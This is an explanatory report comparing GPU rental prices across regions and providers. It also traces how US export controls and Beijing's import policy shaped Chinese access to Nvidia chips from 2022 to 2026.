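# Regional GPU rental prices and Chinese access to controlled AI chips

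## What is being rented, and what do US export controls restrict?

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does thousands of simple calculations at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw video game images, and researchers began using them for other work in the early 2010s. After a GPU-trained image-recognition program succeeded in 2012, the American chip company Nvidia redirected its investment towards artificial intelligence (AI), according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Large AI models now need thousands of these chips for training (building the model from data) and inference (running the finished model for its users). Some developers buy the chips, but many rent them from a cloud company, which keeps the machines in its own data centre and lets customers use them over a network.

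GPU rental prices differ from country to country. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most capable AI chips to China, which has become a partly separate market with its own prices and supply channels. In 2024 some of the restricted chips rented for less in China than in the United States. By late 2026 sellers in China were asking several times the American price for a top server. Understanding either fact requires knowing exactly what a customer rents and which chips the controls covered at the time.

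### GPU-hours, servers and three kinds of price

Providers usually price rentals by the GPU-hour, meaning the use of one GPU for one hour. The customer pays whether the chip is busy or idle. The price normally covers electricity, cooling and the rest of the machine, but storage and transferring data out of the data centre may cost extra. The amount of computing in a GPU-hour depends on the model. Nvidia's H100 can perform about three times as many operations per hour as the older A100.

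For serious work, customers rent whole servers, and the standard server has eight GPUs. The GPUs sit on one board, connected by links that carry data much faster than an ordinary network. The server also has two general-purpose processors, which run the operating system and feed data to the GPUs, along with solid-state storage and typically about two terabytes of ordinary memory. Network cards, often one per GPU, connect the server to others in a cluster. An eight-GPU H100 server can draw about 10 kilowatts.

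Most Chinese quotes are for the eight-GPU server, often by the month. Dividing a monthly quote by eight, then by the roughly 730 hours in a month, gives the price per GPU-hour. For example, a server rented at $12,000 a month would cost 12,000 ÷ (8 × 730), or about $2.05 per GPU-hour. This assumes the customer pays for every hour of the month, as in monthly rental but unlike most hourly rental.

GPU rental prices can be list, contract or spot prices. A list price is the public price at which a provider offers a GPU without a long commitment. The hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Alibaba, publish list prices that their big customers seldom pay. Neoclouds, smaller companies whose main business is renting out GPUs, often list the same chip for much less. A contract price is what the two sides agree per GPU-hour for a fixed term, usually one to three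 years. It tends to be lower than the list price because the provider is assured of income for the whole term and can borrow against it. The spot price is the current market price for short-term rental, which data companies often publish as an index. (Amazon also uses "spot" more narrowly, for machines that it may take back at short notice.) Spot prices move first, and can fall below contract prices in a glut and rise above them in a shortage.

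The price gap is the difference between the price in China and the price of the same product in an unrestricted market on the same date. It is informative only when the two prices are also of the same kind. For example, a three-year contract in China will look cheap next to a hyperscaler's list price in Virginia even if the two markets are identical. Published Chinese prices often omit the length of the commitment.

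### The chips, and how US rules measure them

American export rules rank chips by total processing performance, or TPP. The formula is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023); the bureau, BIS for short, is the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. In each step the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, which counts as two operations, so the formula includes a factor of 2. Manufacturers' data sheets already count each step as two operations, so TPP is the listed rate, in trillions of operations per second, times the bit length of the numbers being multiplied. The H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and 989 × 16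 gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. The threshold for the strictest category is 4,800, which a chip reaches at 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second.

Multiplying by bit length stops a manufacturer from changing a chip's score by quoting its speed at a lower bit length. A typical GPU does twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones in the same time, so its TPP is the same either way. If the results differ, BIS uses the highest. BIS also uses the rate for dense calculations, in which the chip skips nothing, so advertised rates can mislead. Nvidia advertises the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second, but that rate applies only when half of certain values are zero and the chip can skip them.

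Seven Nvidia chips recur in the price data. The speeds here are Nvidia's published dense rates.

| Chip | Released | Speed (trillion 16-bit operations per second) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB per second) | TPP | Export to China, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 312 | 40 or 80 | 1.6–2.0 | 4,992 | Licence required; case-by-case review possible |
| H100 | 2022 | 989 | 80 | 3.35 | about 15,800 | Licence required; case-by-case review possible |
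| H800 | 2023 | 989 | 80 | 3.35 | about 15,800 | Licence required; in effect barred |
| H20 | 2024 | 148 | 96 | 4.0 | 2,368 | Licence required; US allowed sales from summer 2025, Beijing was refusing imports late that year |
| H200 | 2024 | 989 | 141 | 4.8 | about 15,800 | Licence required, case by case; Nvidia had stopped shipping by 17 November 2026 |
| B200 | 2024 | 2,250 | 180–192 | about 8 | 36,000 | Licence required; presumption of denial |
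| B300 | 2025 | 2,250 | 270–288 | about 8 | 54,000–60,000 | Licence required; presumption of denial |

The first letter of each chip's name stands for its Nvidia generation (Ampere, Hopper or Blackwell). The B300's high TPP comes from 4-bit arithmetic, which it does much faster than the B200. Its TPP is given as a range because Nvidia quotes different rates for different systems.

Nvidia designed two of the seven, the H800 and the H20, for the Chinese market under the export rules in force at the time. The H800 calculates as fast as an H100 but exchanges data with other chips at less than half the rate. The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's computing speed, but it has more memory and higher memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its own memory. Memory bandwidth often limits how fast a model produces text, but TPP does not include it. The H20's rank in the table is therefore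 not a measure of how much work it does for its rent.

### US rules from 2022 to 2026

The first controls, in October 2022, applied to chips that reached both the processing limit of 4,800 and a data-transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second to other chips. The A100 reached both, so *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes the rule as a ban on chips at or above the A100's level. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with the transfer rate cut to 400 gigabytes per second. Chinese companies could import both without a licence until the rules changed again, about a year for the A800 but only some months for the H800, which came out in 2023.

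BIS closed that route in October 2023 by dropping the transfer-rate test. A TPP of 4,800 was now enough to put a chip in the strictest category, regardless of its transfer rate. To catch smaller chips that buyers could combine, the agency added a measure called performance density, which is the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A data-centre chip with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 needed a licence if its density was 1.6 or more, and one with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400 needed a licence if its density was 3.2 or more. The H20 falls just under these thresholds. Its TPP is 2,368 and its die area is about 814 square millimetres, giving a density of about 2.9.

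The 2023 rule also extended licence requirements to most of the Middle East and Central Asia. BIS would by default refuse licences for sales to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even for a data centre elsewhere. Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand were outside the listed country groups, so a local or American cloud company could still install the best chips there without a licence.

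In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 would now need a licence. In July it said it would grant the licences, but the requirement stayed in place. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

A larger change followed on 8 December 2025, when President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200. The US government would take 25% of the proceeds, which Trump called a tariff and lawyers writing on JD Supra called a fee. McGuire calculated that the H200 had over six times the processing power of the H20, previously the best chip Nvidia could sell in China. The H200 also had 20% more memory bandwidth than the B30A, a Blackwell chip for the Chinese market that Trump had declined to allow.

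The formal rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), took effect on 15 January 2026. It replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 is well below both limits, while its B200 exceeds both. The TPP limit seems to have been based on AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of 20,800 according to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*.

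The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) summarises the conditions for case-by-case review. An exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay orders from American customers or take factory capacity away from them. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers to keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the manufacturer has shipped to customers in the United States. On a plain reading, this last condition sets the H800's quota at zero, because Nvidia made the chip for China and never sold it in the United States.

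The opening also covered only exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. The presumption of denial remained for re-exports from third countries and for Chinese companies that wanted to own the chips in a data centre abroad. So H200s made in Taiwan had to pass through the United States first, where the laboratory could test them and the government could collect its 25%.

### Beijing's limits, and what arrived

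China can block imports of chips that the US has licensed for export. In the summer of 2025, just as H20 sales were resuming, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the chip and discouraged companies from ordering it. By the end of the year, China was refusing H20 imports. McGuire thought this was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get US permission for sales of better chips.

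That explanation does not fit the following year very well, when Washington offered much better chips and Beijing blocked most of them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, written early in 2026, had already warned that Beijing could approve imports selectively or make them conditional on purchases of domestic chips, and that H200 sales did not seem to be changing China's drive to build its own AI industry from the chip upwards. A wish to reduce dependence on American suppliers explains the refusals in both years, though bargaining may have contributed to the first.

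Deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips to China were slow. In May 2026 Reuters reported that the United States had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including the e-commerce and cloud group Alibaba, the games and messaging company Tencent, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In mid-July *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) still described deliveries as negligible. The first H200s for ByteDance and Tencent arrived in August, under import licences that Beijing granted one at a time. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company's American licence covered up to about 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

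By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, AsiaOne, 2026). One source said several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 chips in recent months. In July, Chinese officials had reportedly told companies that they could apply for limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, and should prefer Chinese chips for inference.

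On an earnings call on 17 November, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October but was no longer shipping them, and that its forecast included no further sales. Kress gave no reason for the halt and did not say whether it was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

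The sales figure and the Hong Kong stockpile are hard to reconcile. At an assumed $25,000 a chip, $2.4 billion buys about 96,000 H200s, while 600,000 would cost about $15 billion. Nvidia may have booked part of the stock in other quarters or not yet booked it, or the anonymous estimate may be too high. The revenue figure is more reliable because it comes from the company's own accounts, and the number of chips it implies is of the same order of magnitude as several deliveries of 10,000. Either way, the H200s that reached Chinese data centres through official channels were a small part of what American licences allowed.

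A shortage of H200s in China in late 2026 reflects Beijing's import policy at least as much as Washington's export policy, so a high H200 price cannot be attributed to US controls alone. High B200 and B300 prices are easier to attribute to US controls, because Washington has never opened a licensed route for those chips.

### Where a Chinese company can get computing power

A Chinese developer that needs computing power in 2026 has five places to look, and several of the largest companies use more than one.

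Some controlled chips are already in China. Companies could import A100s freely until October 2022, and A800s and later H800s until the autumn of 2023. Later rules did not require owners to return these chips, and they are legal to use. Their owners paid for them long ago, but the chips are ageing, and the A100 dates from 2020.

Chinese companies can also buy permitted chips new, within the limits the US and Chinese governments set at the time. For most of 2024 and early 2025 this meant the H20, and for some months in 2026 a small number of H200s. Chinese buyers have also turned to products that fall below the US thresholds. In October 2026 Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with the export rules, for over $35 billion, or nearly $12,000 a card. The size of these orders suggests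 that official H200 deliveries left much of the demand unmet.

China's grey market sells controlled chips outside Nvidia's authorised channels. Smugglers and intermediaries in third countries supply it. Although H200s had a legal route into China, three people told Reuters that small quantities entered through intermediaries and indirect routes. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records that the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, listed chip smuggling and third-country intermediaries among the ways round the controls at the hearing on 3 December 2026. Nobody publishes sales figures for this trade, so asking prices are some of the best evidence about it.

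Scott's list also included remote access, the use of a chip over a network from another country without importing it. The senator cited reports of Chinese developers working on advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. For years, the law treated remote access very differently from smuggling. McGuire explained at the end of 2025 that US controls let Chinese companies rent American chips through the cloud but did not let them own and operate the chips themselves. McGuire knew of no large AI cluster outside China that a Chinese company owned and ran. The Institute for Security and Technology described cloud access as the easiest route for companies that could not import the hardware. New US rules on remote access followed in November 2026.

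Domestic chips are the remaining source, and the one Beijing would like companies to use. Huawei is the leading designer. Its best chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, performed about 60% as well as an H100 in an assessment, cited by McGuire, by researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Production volume is a tighter constraint than performance. Controls on chipmaking equipment have kept SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, on an older manufacturing process, and high-bandwidth memory is scarce. The US Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while people familiar with Huawei's plans gave figures of 300,000 to 400,000. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put Nvidia's output that year at four to five million.

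## What does the same GPU cost to rent in the United States, Europe, the Middle East and the rest of Asia?

Judging whether a controlled chip is expensive in China requires a comparison price from a place where anyone can rent it, but prices outside China vary widely. In July 2026, H100s rented for between $1.38 and $12.29 per GPU-hour, according to IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026). Most of this almost ninefold range comes from differences in provider and rental terms. Location matters much less, and measuring its effect requires comparing prices from the same provider for the same machine, on the same terms and date.

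### One provider, one machine, many regions

Hyperscalers publish a price for each machine in each region, which is a group of data centres in one area. In late November 2026 Microsoft's cloud, Azure, charged $98.32 an hour for an eight-GPU H100 server in Virginia, or $12.29 per GPU-hour, according to the price tracker CloudPrice's *Standard_ND96isr_H100_v5*. CloudPrice hides most region names, but CloudOptimo's *VM Type* lists them for the same server running Windows. Windows adds $4.416 an hour in every region, which the table below leaves out. Cloud Mercato's *Standard_ND96isr_H100_v5 by Microsoft Azure* has the same figures for Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan.

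*Google Compute Engine Machine Type a3-highgpu-8g* lists Google's prices for a similar server as of February 2026. CloudPrice's *a3-highgpu-8g* shows that by late November Google had lowered the Virginia price by less than 1%, and its most expensive region still cost 43% more than its cheapest. The February percentages are therefore probably still about right.

The third set of prices, from *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*, is for a different product. Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers reserve GPUs for a fixed period, from a day to several weeks, and pay for the whole reservation in advance. These rates applied from July 2026 and were scheduled for revision in October.

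| Location | Azure list price, H100 | Compared with Virginia | Google list price, H100 | Compared with Virginia | AWS reservation, H100 | Compared with Virginia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | $12.29 | | $11.07 | | $5.19 | |
| California | $15.98 | +30% | – | – | $5.19 | 0% |
| London | $15.36 | +25% | – | – | $4.72 | −9% |
| Netherlands | $15.98 | +30% | $14.07 | +27% | – | – |
| Frankfurt | – | – | $13.05 | +18% | – | – |
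| Sweden | $15.98 | +30% | – | – | $4.72 | −9% |
| United Arab Emirates | $17.57 | +43% | – | – | – | – |
| Mumbai | – | – | – | – | $4.72 | −9% |
| Singapore | – | – | $14.28 | +29% | – | – |
| South Korea | $16.59 | +35% | – | – | – | – |
| Tokyo | $17.82 | +45% | $15.83 | +43% | $4.72 | −9% |
| Sydney | $17.83 | +45% | $13.83 | +25% | $4.72 | −9% |

Prices are in US dollars per GPU-hour. A dash means that the list has no price for that place.

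Microsoft and Google charge more in Europe and Asia than in Virginia, but Amazon charged less there for H100s. Amazon revises its reservation prices according to supply and demand, so the lower prices abroad suggest that demand was greater in the United States. Its H200 prices differed less by region. One of its two H200 servers cost $5.97 per GPU-hour in all eleven listed locations, from Ohio to Mumbai. The other, whose processors exchange data with the GPUs faster, cost 10% more in the United States than elsewhere.

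Prices can vary as much within the United States as between continents. Azure charges the same in California as in Sweden. Compared with Virginia, Google charged 12% more in Ohio and 10% more in Belgium. In January 2026, ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices* reported H200 reservations at $49.75 an hour per server in northern California, 25% more than the $39.80 charged in most other regions. Amazon had removed this difference by July. "The US price" in a comparison usually means the price in a cheap region such as Virginia, Iowa or Oregon.

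Microsoft seems to set Azure's regional prices by multiplying its Virginia price. In nearly every region, the price is almost exactly 1.20, 1.23, 1.25, 1.30, 1.35, 1.43, 1.45 or 1.55 times the Virginia price. Prices based on local electricity, rent and wages would not produce such round ratios.

Its H200 server follows the same pattern. In June the comparison site gpu-cost.pages.dev listed it at $10.60 per GPU-hour in Virginia. Cloud Mercato's November prices were higher than that by 17% in Indonesia, 25% in France, 30% in Germany, and 43% in both the United Arab Emirates and Norway. The markup in Poland is 54% for the H200 server and 30% for the H100 server, while in South Africa it is 46% and 72%. The two servers need similar amounts of power and space, so local operating costs cannot explain why their markups differ so much in the same country.

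Public evidence on Gulf prices is thin. The only Gulf location on these lists is Azure's region in the United Arab Emirates. Amazon's reservation list and Google's February list include none, although Google Cloud's *GPU pricing* lists Doha and Dammam among the company's regions. The Gulf's largest AI data-centre projects sell capacity through private contracts, so Microsoft's 43% list-price markup is a poor guide to what a large tenant in Abu Dhabi would pay.

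### Mistaking a provider gap for a regional gap

In the table, Amazon's H100 price in Sweden is 62% lower than Azure's in Virginia, while Azure's price in Sweden is about three times Amazon's in Virginia. All four prices are genuine, but neither comparison separates the effect of location from the difference between providers.

Part of the difference arises because Amazon's reservations require payment in advance. Prices also differ between providers when the terms are the same. Amazon's list price for an H100 in Virginia was $6.88 per GPU-hour in April 2026, according to Holori's *AWS p5.48xlarge Price*, compared with $11.07 at Google and $12.29 at Azure. Amazon had also charged $12.29 until June 2025, when it cut the list prices of its H100 servers by up to 45%, as announced in AWS's *Pricing and usage model updates for Amazon EC2 instances* (2025). Microsoft did not follow, so a comparison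 using Amazon for one country and Microsoft for another would have shown a large regional gap opening that month, although the only change was Amazon's price cut.

The length of the commitment can affect the price more than the region does. Google charged $4.86 per GPU-hour for an H100 in Iowa on a three-year commitment, 56% below its list price there. The three-year price in Tokyo was $6.95. Tokyo was 43% more expensive than Iowa at both list and three-year prices, but a three-year customer in Tokyo still paid much less than a customer in Iowa with no commitment.

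Prices for interruptible machines, which the provider may take back at short notice, vary even more. On one day in April, Amazon's interruptible H100 servers cost between $15.64 and $55.04 an hour across groups of data centres in northern Virginia. Google's interruptible H100s cost about twice as much in Frankfurt as in Virginia and two and a half times as much in Tokyo, while its list prices in those cities were only 18% and 43% above Virginia's.

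### The price rise of 2026

H100 rents fell for about two years before they rose. The research firm SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 providers, buyers and sellers of computing power, and also publishes a composite index that mixes several kinds of price. The history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* includes these figures for one H100-hour:

| Period | Composite index | On demand (no commitment) | One-year contract |
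|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2024 | $4.77 | $3.90 | $2.20–2.50 |
| October–December 2024 | $3.91 | $2.85–3.15 | $1.90–2.10 |
| April–June 2025 | $3.34 | $2.50–3.00 | $1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.45–1.95 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | Sold out | $2.00–2.70 |

The ranges cover the middle half of the prices in the survey. The midpoint for a one-year contract rose almost 40%, from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Many in the industry had expected prices to fall, since the newer Blackwell chips do the same work more cheaply.

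SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) attributes the rise to fast-growing use of AI coding agents, open models, and image and video generators, and to a tighter supply of GPUs. Memory chips became much more expensive, and server manufacturers raised their prices by more than the extra cost. Some cloud companies delayed or abandoned purchases as a result, which kept new GPUs off the rental market. When SemiAnalysis looked for as few as 64 H100s or H200s, half of the providers it asked had none left.

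Amazon then raised its GPU reservation prices by about 15% in January and by about 20% more on 1 July, according to Converge Digest's *AWS Raises EC2 Prices by About 20% for AI GPU Reservations* (2026) and ITPro. After the July increase, reserving an H100 in Ohio cost $5.19 an hour, up from $3.93 in March 2025.

Nebius, a neocloud based in Amsterdam, raised its list prices on 1 October. The H100 went from $3.85 to $4.50 per GPU-hour, the H200 from $4.50 to $5.40, the B200 from $7.15 to $8.50 and the B300 from $7.85 to $9.50, according to TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*. The report lists one price for each chip, with no breakdown by region. Nebius has data centres in both Europe and the United States, so its customers may pay the same price in both.

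The B200's spot rental price rose 28% between May and November, while prices rose 22% for 12-month contracts and 14% for 24-month contracts, according to figures from the data company Silicon Data cited in TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. The smaller rise for longer contracts suggests that the market expected the shortage to ease somewhat.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the company had largely sold out of large blocks of committed capacity through 2027 and had already allocated part of 2028, according to InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold out through 2027, with On-Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026). Amazon holds some machines back for customers without commitments, but users still reported difficulty getting them. One user quoted by InfoQ (2026) in January complained that Amazon's list price for GPU servers was mostly an advertisement, because in practice customers had to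 buy the more expensive reservations.

The next table lists the prices closest to the end of 2026. Silicon Data's spot readings, from around 21 November, appear beside its *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)*. The "implied" rental prices for 28 November come from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Both sets of prices may already reflect the US rules on remote access released that month.

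| Chip | Nebius list price | Silicon Data spot index | EconoTimes implied price | AWS reservation, US | Eight-GPU server for a month at Nebius's price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | – | $1.64 | – | $1.48–2.21 | – |
| H100 | $4.50 | $3.10 | $2.95 | $5.19 | $26,300 |
| H200 | $5.40 | – | $6.88 | $5.97–6.87 | $31,500 |
| B200 | $8.50 | $6.94 | $9.52 | $12.36 | $49,600 |
| B300 | $9.50 | $7.59 | $10.85 | $14.04 | $55,500 |

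Neocloud prices are the closest match for most Chinese quotes. Almost any Chinese price would look low against hyperscaler list prices. The comparison also depends on the index used, because EconoTimes' figure for a B300 is 43% higher than Silicon Data's.

Government-subsidised rates are lower still. Under its IndiaAI Mission, India's government pays up to 40% of the cost of computing for approved start-ups, researchers and public bodies. In 2025 it said the average subsidised rate was about 65 rupees (roughly 75 US cents) per GPU-hour. That average includes chips weaker than the H100, so comparing it with Amazon's $4.72 in Mumbai would exaggerate the effect of the subsidy.

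### Why indices disagree about the same chip

In mid-October 2026, one H100 index was $2.74 per GPU-hour and another was $3.53. The first measured completed rentals from neoclouds and gave more weight to larger ones, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The second was the median of 36 advertised prices from 34 providers. Much of the difference is probably because the median gives full weight to expensive providers even if they have no customers, while the index of completed rentals excludes them.

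Indices also weight sellers differently. SemiAnalysis' composite gives hyperscalers more weight than neoclouds and marketplaces, which tends to raise the price it reports. Its H100 price also includes contract prices from surveys, and these tend to bring it down.

These choices affect the trend as well as the level. Between October 2025 and March 2026, SemiAnalysis' composite slipped from $2.84 to $2.80 while its one-year contract price rose by almost 40%. Providers usually set an on-demand price and keep it for months, so when demand rises, the machines fill up first and the price changes later, if at all. SemiAnalysis therefore considers the share of machines in use a better guide to demand for these rentals than the price. Most rentals by value are under longer contracts with privately negotiated prices, so indices built from public price lists can miss a developing shortage.

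The differences between the late-November prices are less consistent. Reversing the weekly changes that EconoTimes reported gives implied prices for 21 November of about $2.89 for the H100, $9.09 for the B200 and $11.51 for the B300. Silicon Data's figures for about the same date were $3.10, $6.94 and $7.59. EconoTimes was 7% lower for the H100 but 31% higher for the B200 and 52% higher for the B300. If the sources had only treated discounts differently, all three prices would probably have differed in the same direction. The cause is unclear because EconoTimes does not explain how it calculates an implied price. However, the gap is widest for the newest chip, which probably has fewer rentals to measure.

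For comparisons over time, one index from start to finish is safer than the latest figure from whichever index is available.

### What makes one region more expensive than another

Electricity prices are the obvious possible explanation for the regional differences. An H100 server uses 10 kilowatts, or 1.25 kilowatts per GPU. If cooling and other losses add 30%, each GPU takes about 1.6 kilowatt-hours per hour of use. That electricity costs 13 cents at 8 US cents per kilowatt-hour, and 26 cents at 16 cents per kilowatt-hour.

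Doubling the price of electricity therefore adds 13 cents to an H100-hour, which is 3% of Nebius's list price and 1% of Azure's in Virginia. Azure charges $3.69 more per GPU-hour in the Netherlands than in Virginia. Electricity could explain that gap only if Dutch power cost over $2 more per kilowatt-hour. Azure's markup on the H200 is the same in the United Arab Emirates as in Norway, where hydropower keeps electricity fairly cheap by European standards.

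Import duty has a similarly small effect. Suppose a server with eight GPUs costs $300,000 and is rented out for 80% of a four-year life, or about 224,000 GPU-hours. A 10% duty would add 13 cents per GPU-hour. Most places in the regional table charge no duty on computers, because they belong to a World Trade Organization agreement that removes it. Value-added tax matters little to most businesses because they can usually reclaim it, and cloud companies generally leave it out of their list prices.

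Data-centre space costs more in some cities than in others. At an assumed rent of $200 a month per kilowatt, the space for one H100 costs about 34 cents an hour, so doubling the rent would add another 34 cents. That is about a tenth of the gap between Google's H100 prices in Singapore and Virginia, which is $3.22 an hour.

A shortage of space can also raise GPU prices, even if the rent on that space stays the same, because customers compete for the GPUs already in a city when providers cannot install more. One user quoted by InfoQ in January recalled Microsoft's chief executive saying that the company had GPUs in warehouses and nowhere to put them. Providers sell spare capacity as interruptible machines, so Google's high prices for these in Frankfurt, Sydney and Tokyo would fit a local shortage. In Singapore, by contrast, Google's interruptible price was 29% above Virginia's, the same markup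 as on its list price.

Data-residency rules may require customers such as banks and hospitals to keep their records in the country, which prevents them from using a cheaper region abroad and leaves them fewer providers to choose from. The effect on prices is hard to measure. As a rough comparison, reserving a B200 or B300 in Amazon's separate US regions for government work, which must meet stricter rules, costs 4% more than in an ordinary US region. That premium reflects the cost of compliance more than a lack of competition, so the effect in a small national market could be larger.

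A company training a model can shop around the world for GPUs more freely than one serving local users, because training is less sensitive to delay. A signal through optical fibre takes at least 150 milliseconds to travel from Singapore to Virginia and back, which is noticeable in a voice conversation but makes almost no difference to a training run that lasts for weeks.

All prices in the regional table are in dollars, so exchange rates do not explain the gaps between them. Exchange rates can, however, affect the bills of customers who pay in other currencies. Microsoft converts its dollar prices at a rate taken near the end of each month and applies that rate throughout the following month, according to *Azure Machine Learning pricing*. If a currency falls by 5% during the month, a local customer's bill is worth about 5% less in dollars until the next reset. Google publishes separate price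 lists for other currencies.

Doubled electricity prices, a 10% import duty and doubled rent would together add about 60 cents to the cost of an H100-hour. That is 13% of Nebius's list price but only a sixth of Azure's markup in the Netherlands. Wages and smaller local operations may account for some of the remaining markup. Azure uses round multipliers and marks up two similar servers in Poland by different amounts, which suggests that much of the remainder is margin.

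Large customers do not necessarily escape these markups by negotiating. InfoQ noted that AWS's enterprise discounts are usually a percentage of the public price, so a 15% increase in that price raises the customer's bill by 15%. Likewise, if Microsoft gave a customer 40% off in every region, an H100-hour would cost $7.37 in Virginia and $9.59 in the Netherlands, still 30% more.

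## Why did controlled GPUs rent for less in China than in the United States in 2024?

In September 2024 the Financial Times reported that four small Chinese cloud providers were asking about $6 an hour for a server with eight A100s, while similar providers in the United States asked about $10. The 40% discount was surprising because Washington had restricted A100 exports to China almost two years earlier. Two summaries of the article, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's AI GPUs are cheaper to rent in China* and TrendForce's *China Bypasses Restrictions to Acquire NVIDIA Chips* (2024), link the low price to a plentiful supply of chips obtained despite the controls. That supply explains only part of the discount, because smuggling costs money and so could bring Chinese prices down towards American ones but hardly below them. The most likely reason for the rest is a building boom that left China with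 many small data centres and too few customers for them.

### What the Financial Times compared

The prices work out to $0.75 per GPU-hour in China and $1.25 in the United States. The American price is realistic for a small provider such as the neocloud Lambda Labs. Cloud Mercato's *8x A100 (40 GB SXM4) by Lambda Labs* lists its eight-GPU server in Virginia at $10.32 an hour, or $1.29 per GPU. Amazon charged between $15 and $32 an hour for the same kind of server.

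The large Chinese clouds Alibaba and ByteDance asked roughly $12 to $24 an hour, two to four times as much as the small Chinese sellers. Tom's Hardware reports that discounts brought the large clouds' rates into line with Amazon's. The 40% gap was therefore between small sellers in the two countries. Compared with Amazon's prices, the $6 server was 60% to 81% cheaper.

The evidence is limited to four asking prices, with no contract lengths, memory sizes or completed rentals, so it cannot establish a national market rate. Low A100 rental prices also do not prove smuggling, because some of the servers may have reached China legally before the controls began.

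The H100 is a better test of leakage because the United States never approved its sale to China. TrendForce reports that an eight-GPU H100 server cost as much as 3.2 million yuan in China after the rules tightened in October 2023, and about 2.5 million by September 2024. *Shifting Dynamics in AI Computing Power* (Sun, 2024) put the price at about 2.3 million yuan that November, compared with an official price of around $300,000. At 7.14 yuan to the dollar, the premium over the official price fell from 49% to 17% and then to 7%.

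These are dealers' prices, and the first price was probably near the top of the market. H100s were also losing value outside China as Nvidia prepared to ship its Blackwell chips, so the fall in the yuan price does not measure how many H100s reached China. The shrinking premium is somewhat more informative, but it could reflect weaker Chinese demand as easily as more smuggling.

The Financial Times also reported an estimate by the founder of a Chinese start-up that the country had more than 100,000 H100s. That would be 12,500 servers, worth about 31 billion yuan at the September price. By comparison, Reuters reviewed procurement documents and found 24.7 billion yuan of state investment in computing centres in all of 2024 (Malay Mail, 2025). Private buyers were spending too, so the founder's number is possible. But it is one person's impression of a market whose sellers had good reason to hide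 their stock, so it is weak evidence.

### From yuan per month to dollars per hour

The best-known Chinese H100 rent comes from an article in MIT Technology Review in March 2025. As TechSpot retells it, an eight-GPU H100 server rented for 75,000 yuan a month, down from a high of around 180,000. To compare that with an American price:

dollars per GPU-hour = yuan per server per month ÷ (yuan per dollar × 8 GPUs × 730 hours)

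KrASIA's *Nvidia GPU rentals drop sharply, but experts say no cause for panic*, an English version of a report by the Chinese business outlet 36Kr, uses an exchange rate of about 7.14 yuan to the dollar. At that rate, the server costs 75,000 yuan, or $10,500, a month. That is about $1,313 a month for each of its eight GPUs, or $1.80 per GPU-hour in a 730-hour month.

KrASIA gives the earlier H100 rent as 120,000 to 180,000 yuan "per card", although it also says that the cards rented in groups of eight. A rent that high for a single H100 would be $23 to $35 an hour. The figure is far more believable as the rent for a server of eight, which works out to $2.88 to $4.32 per GPU-hour and agrees with TechSpot.

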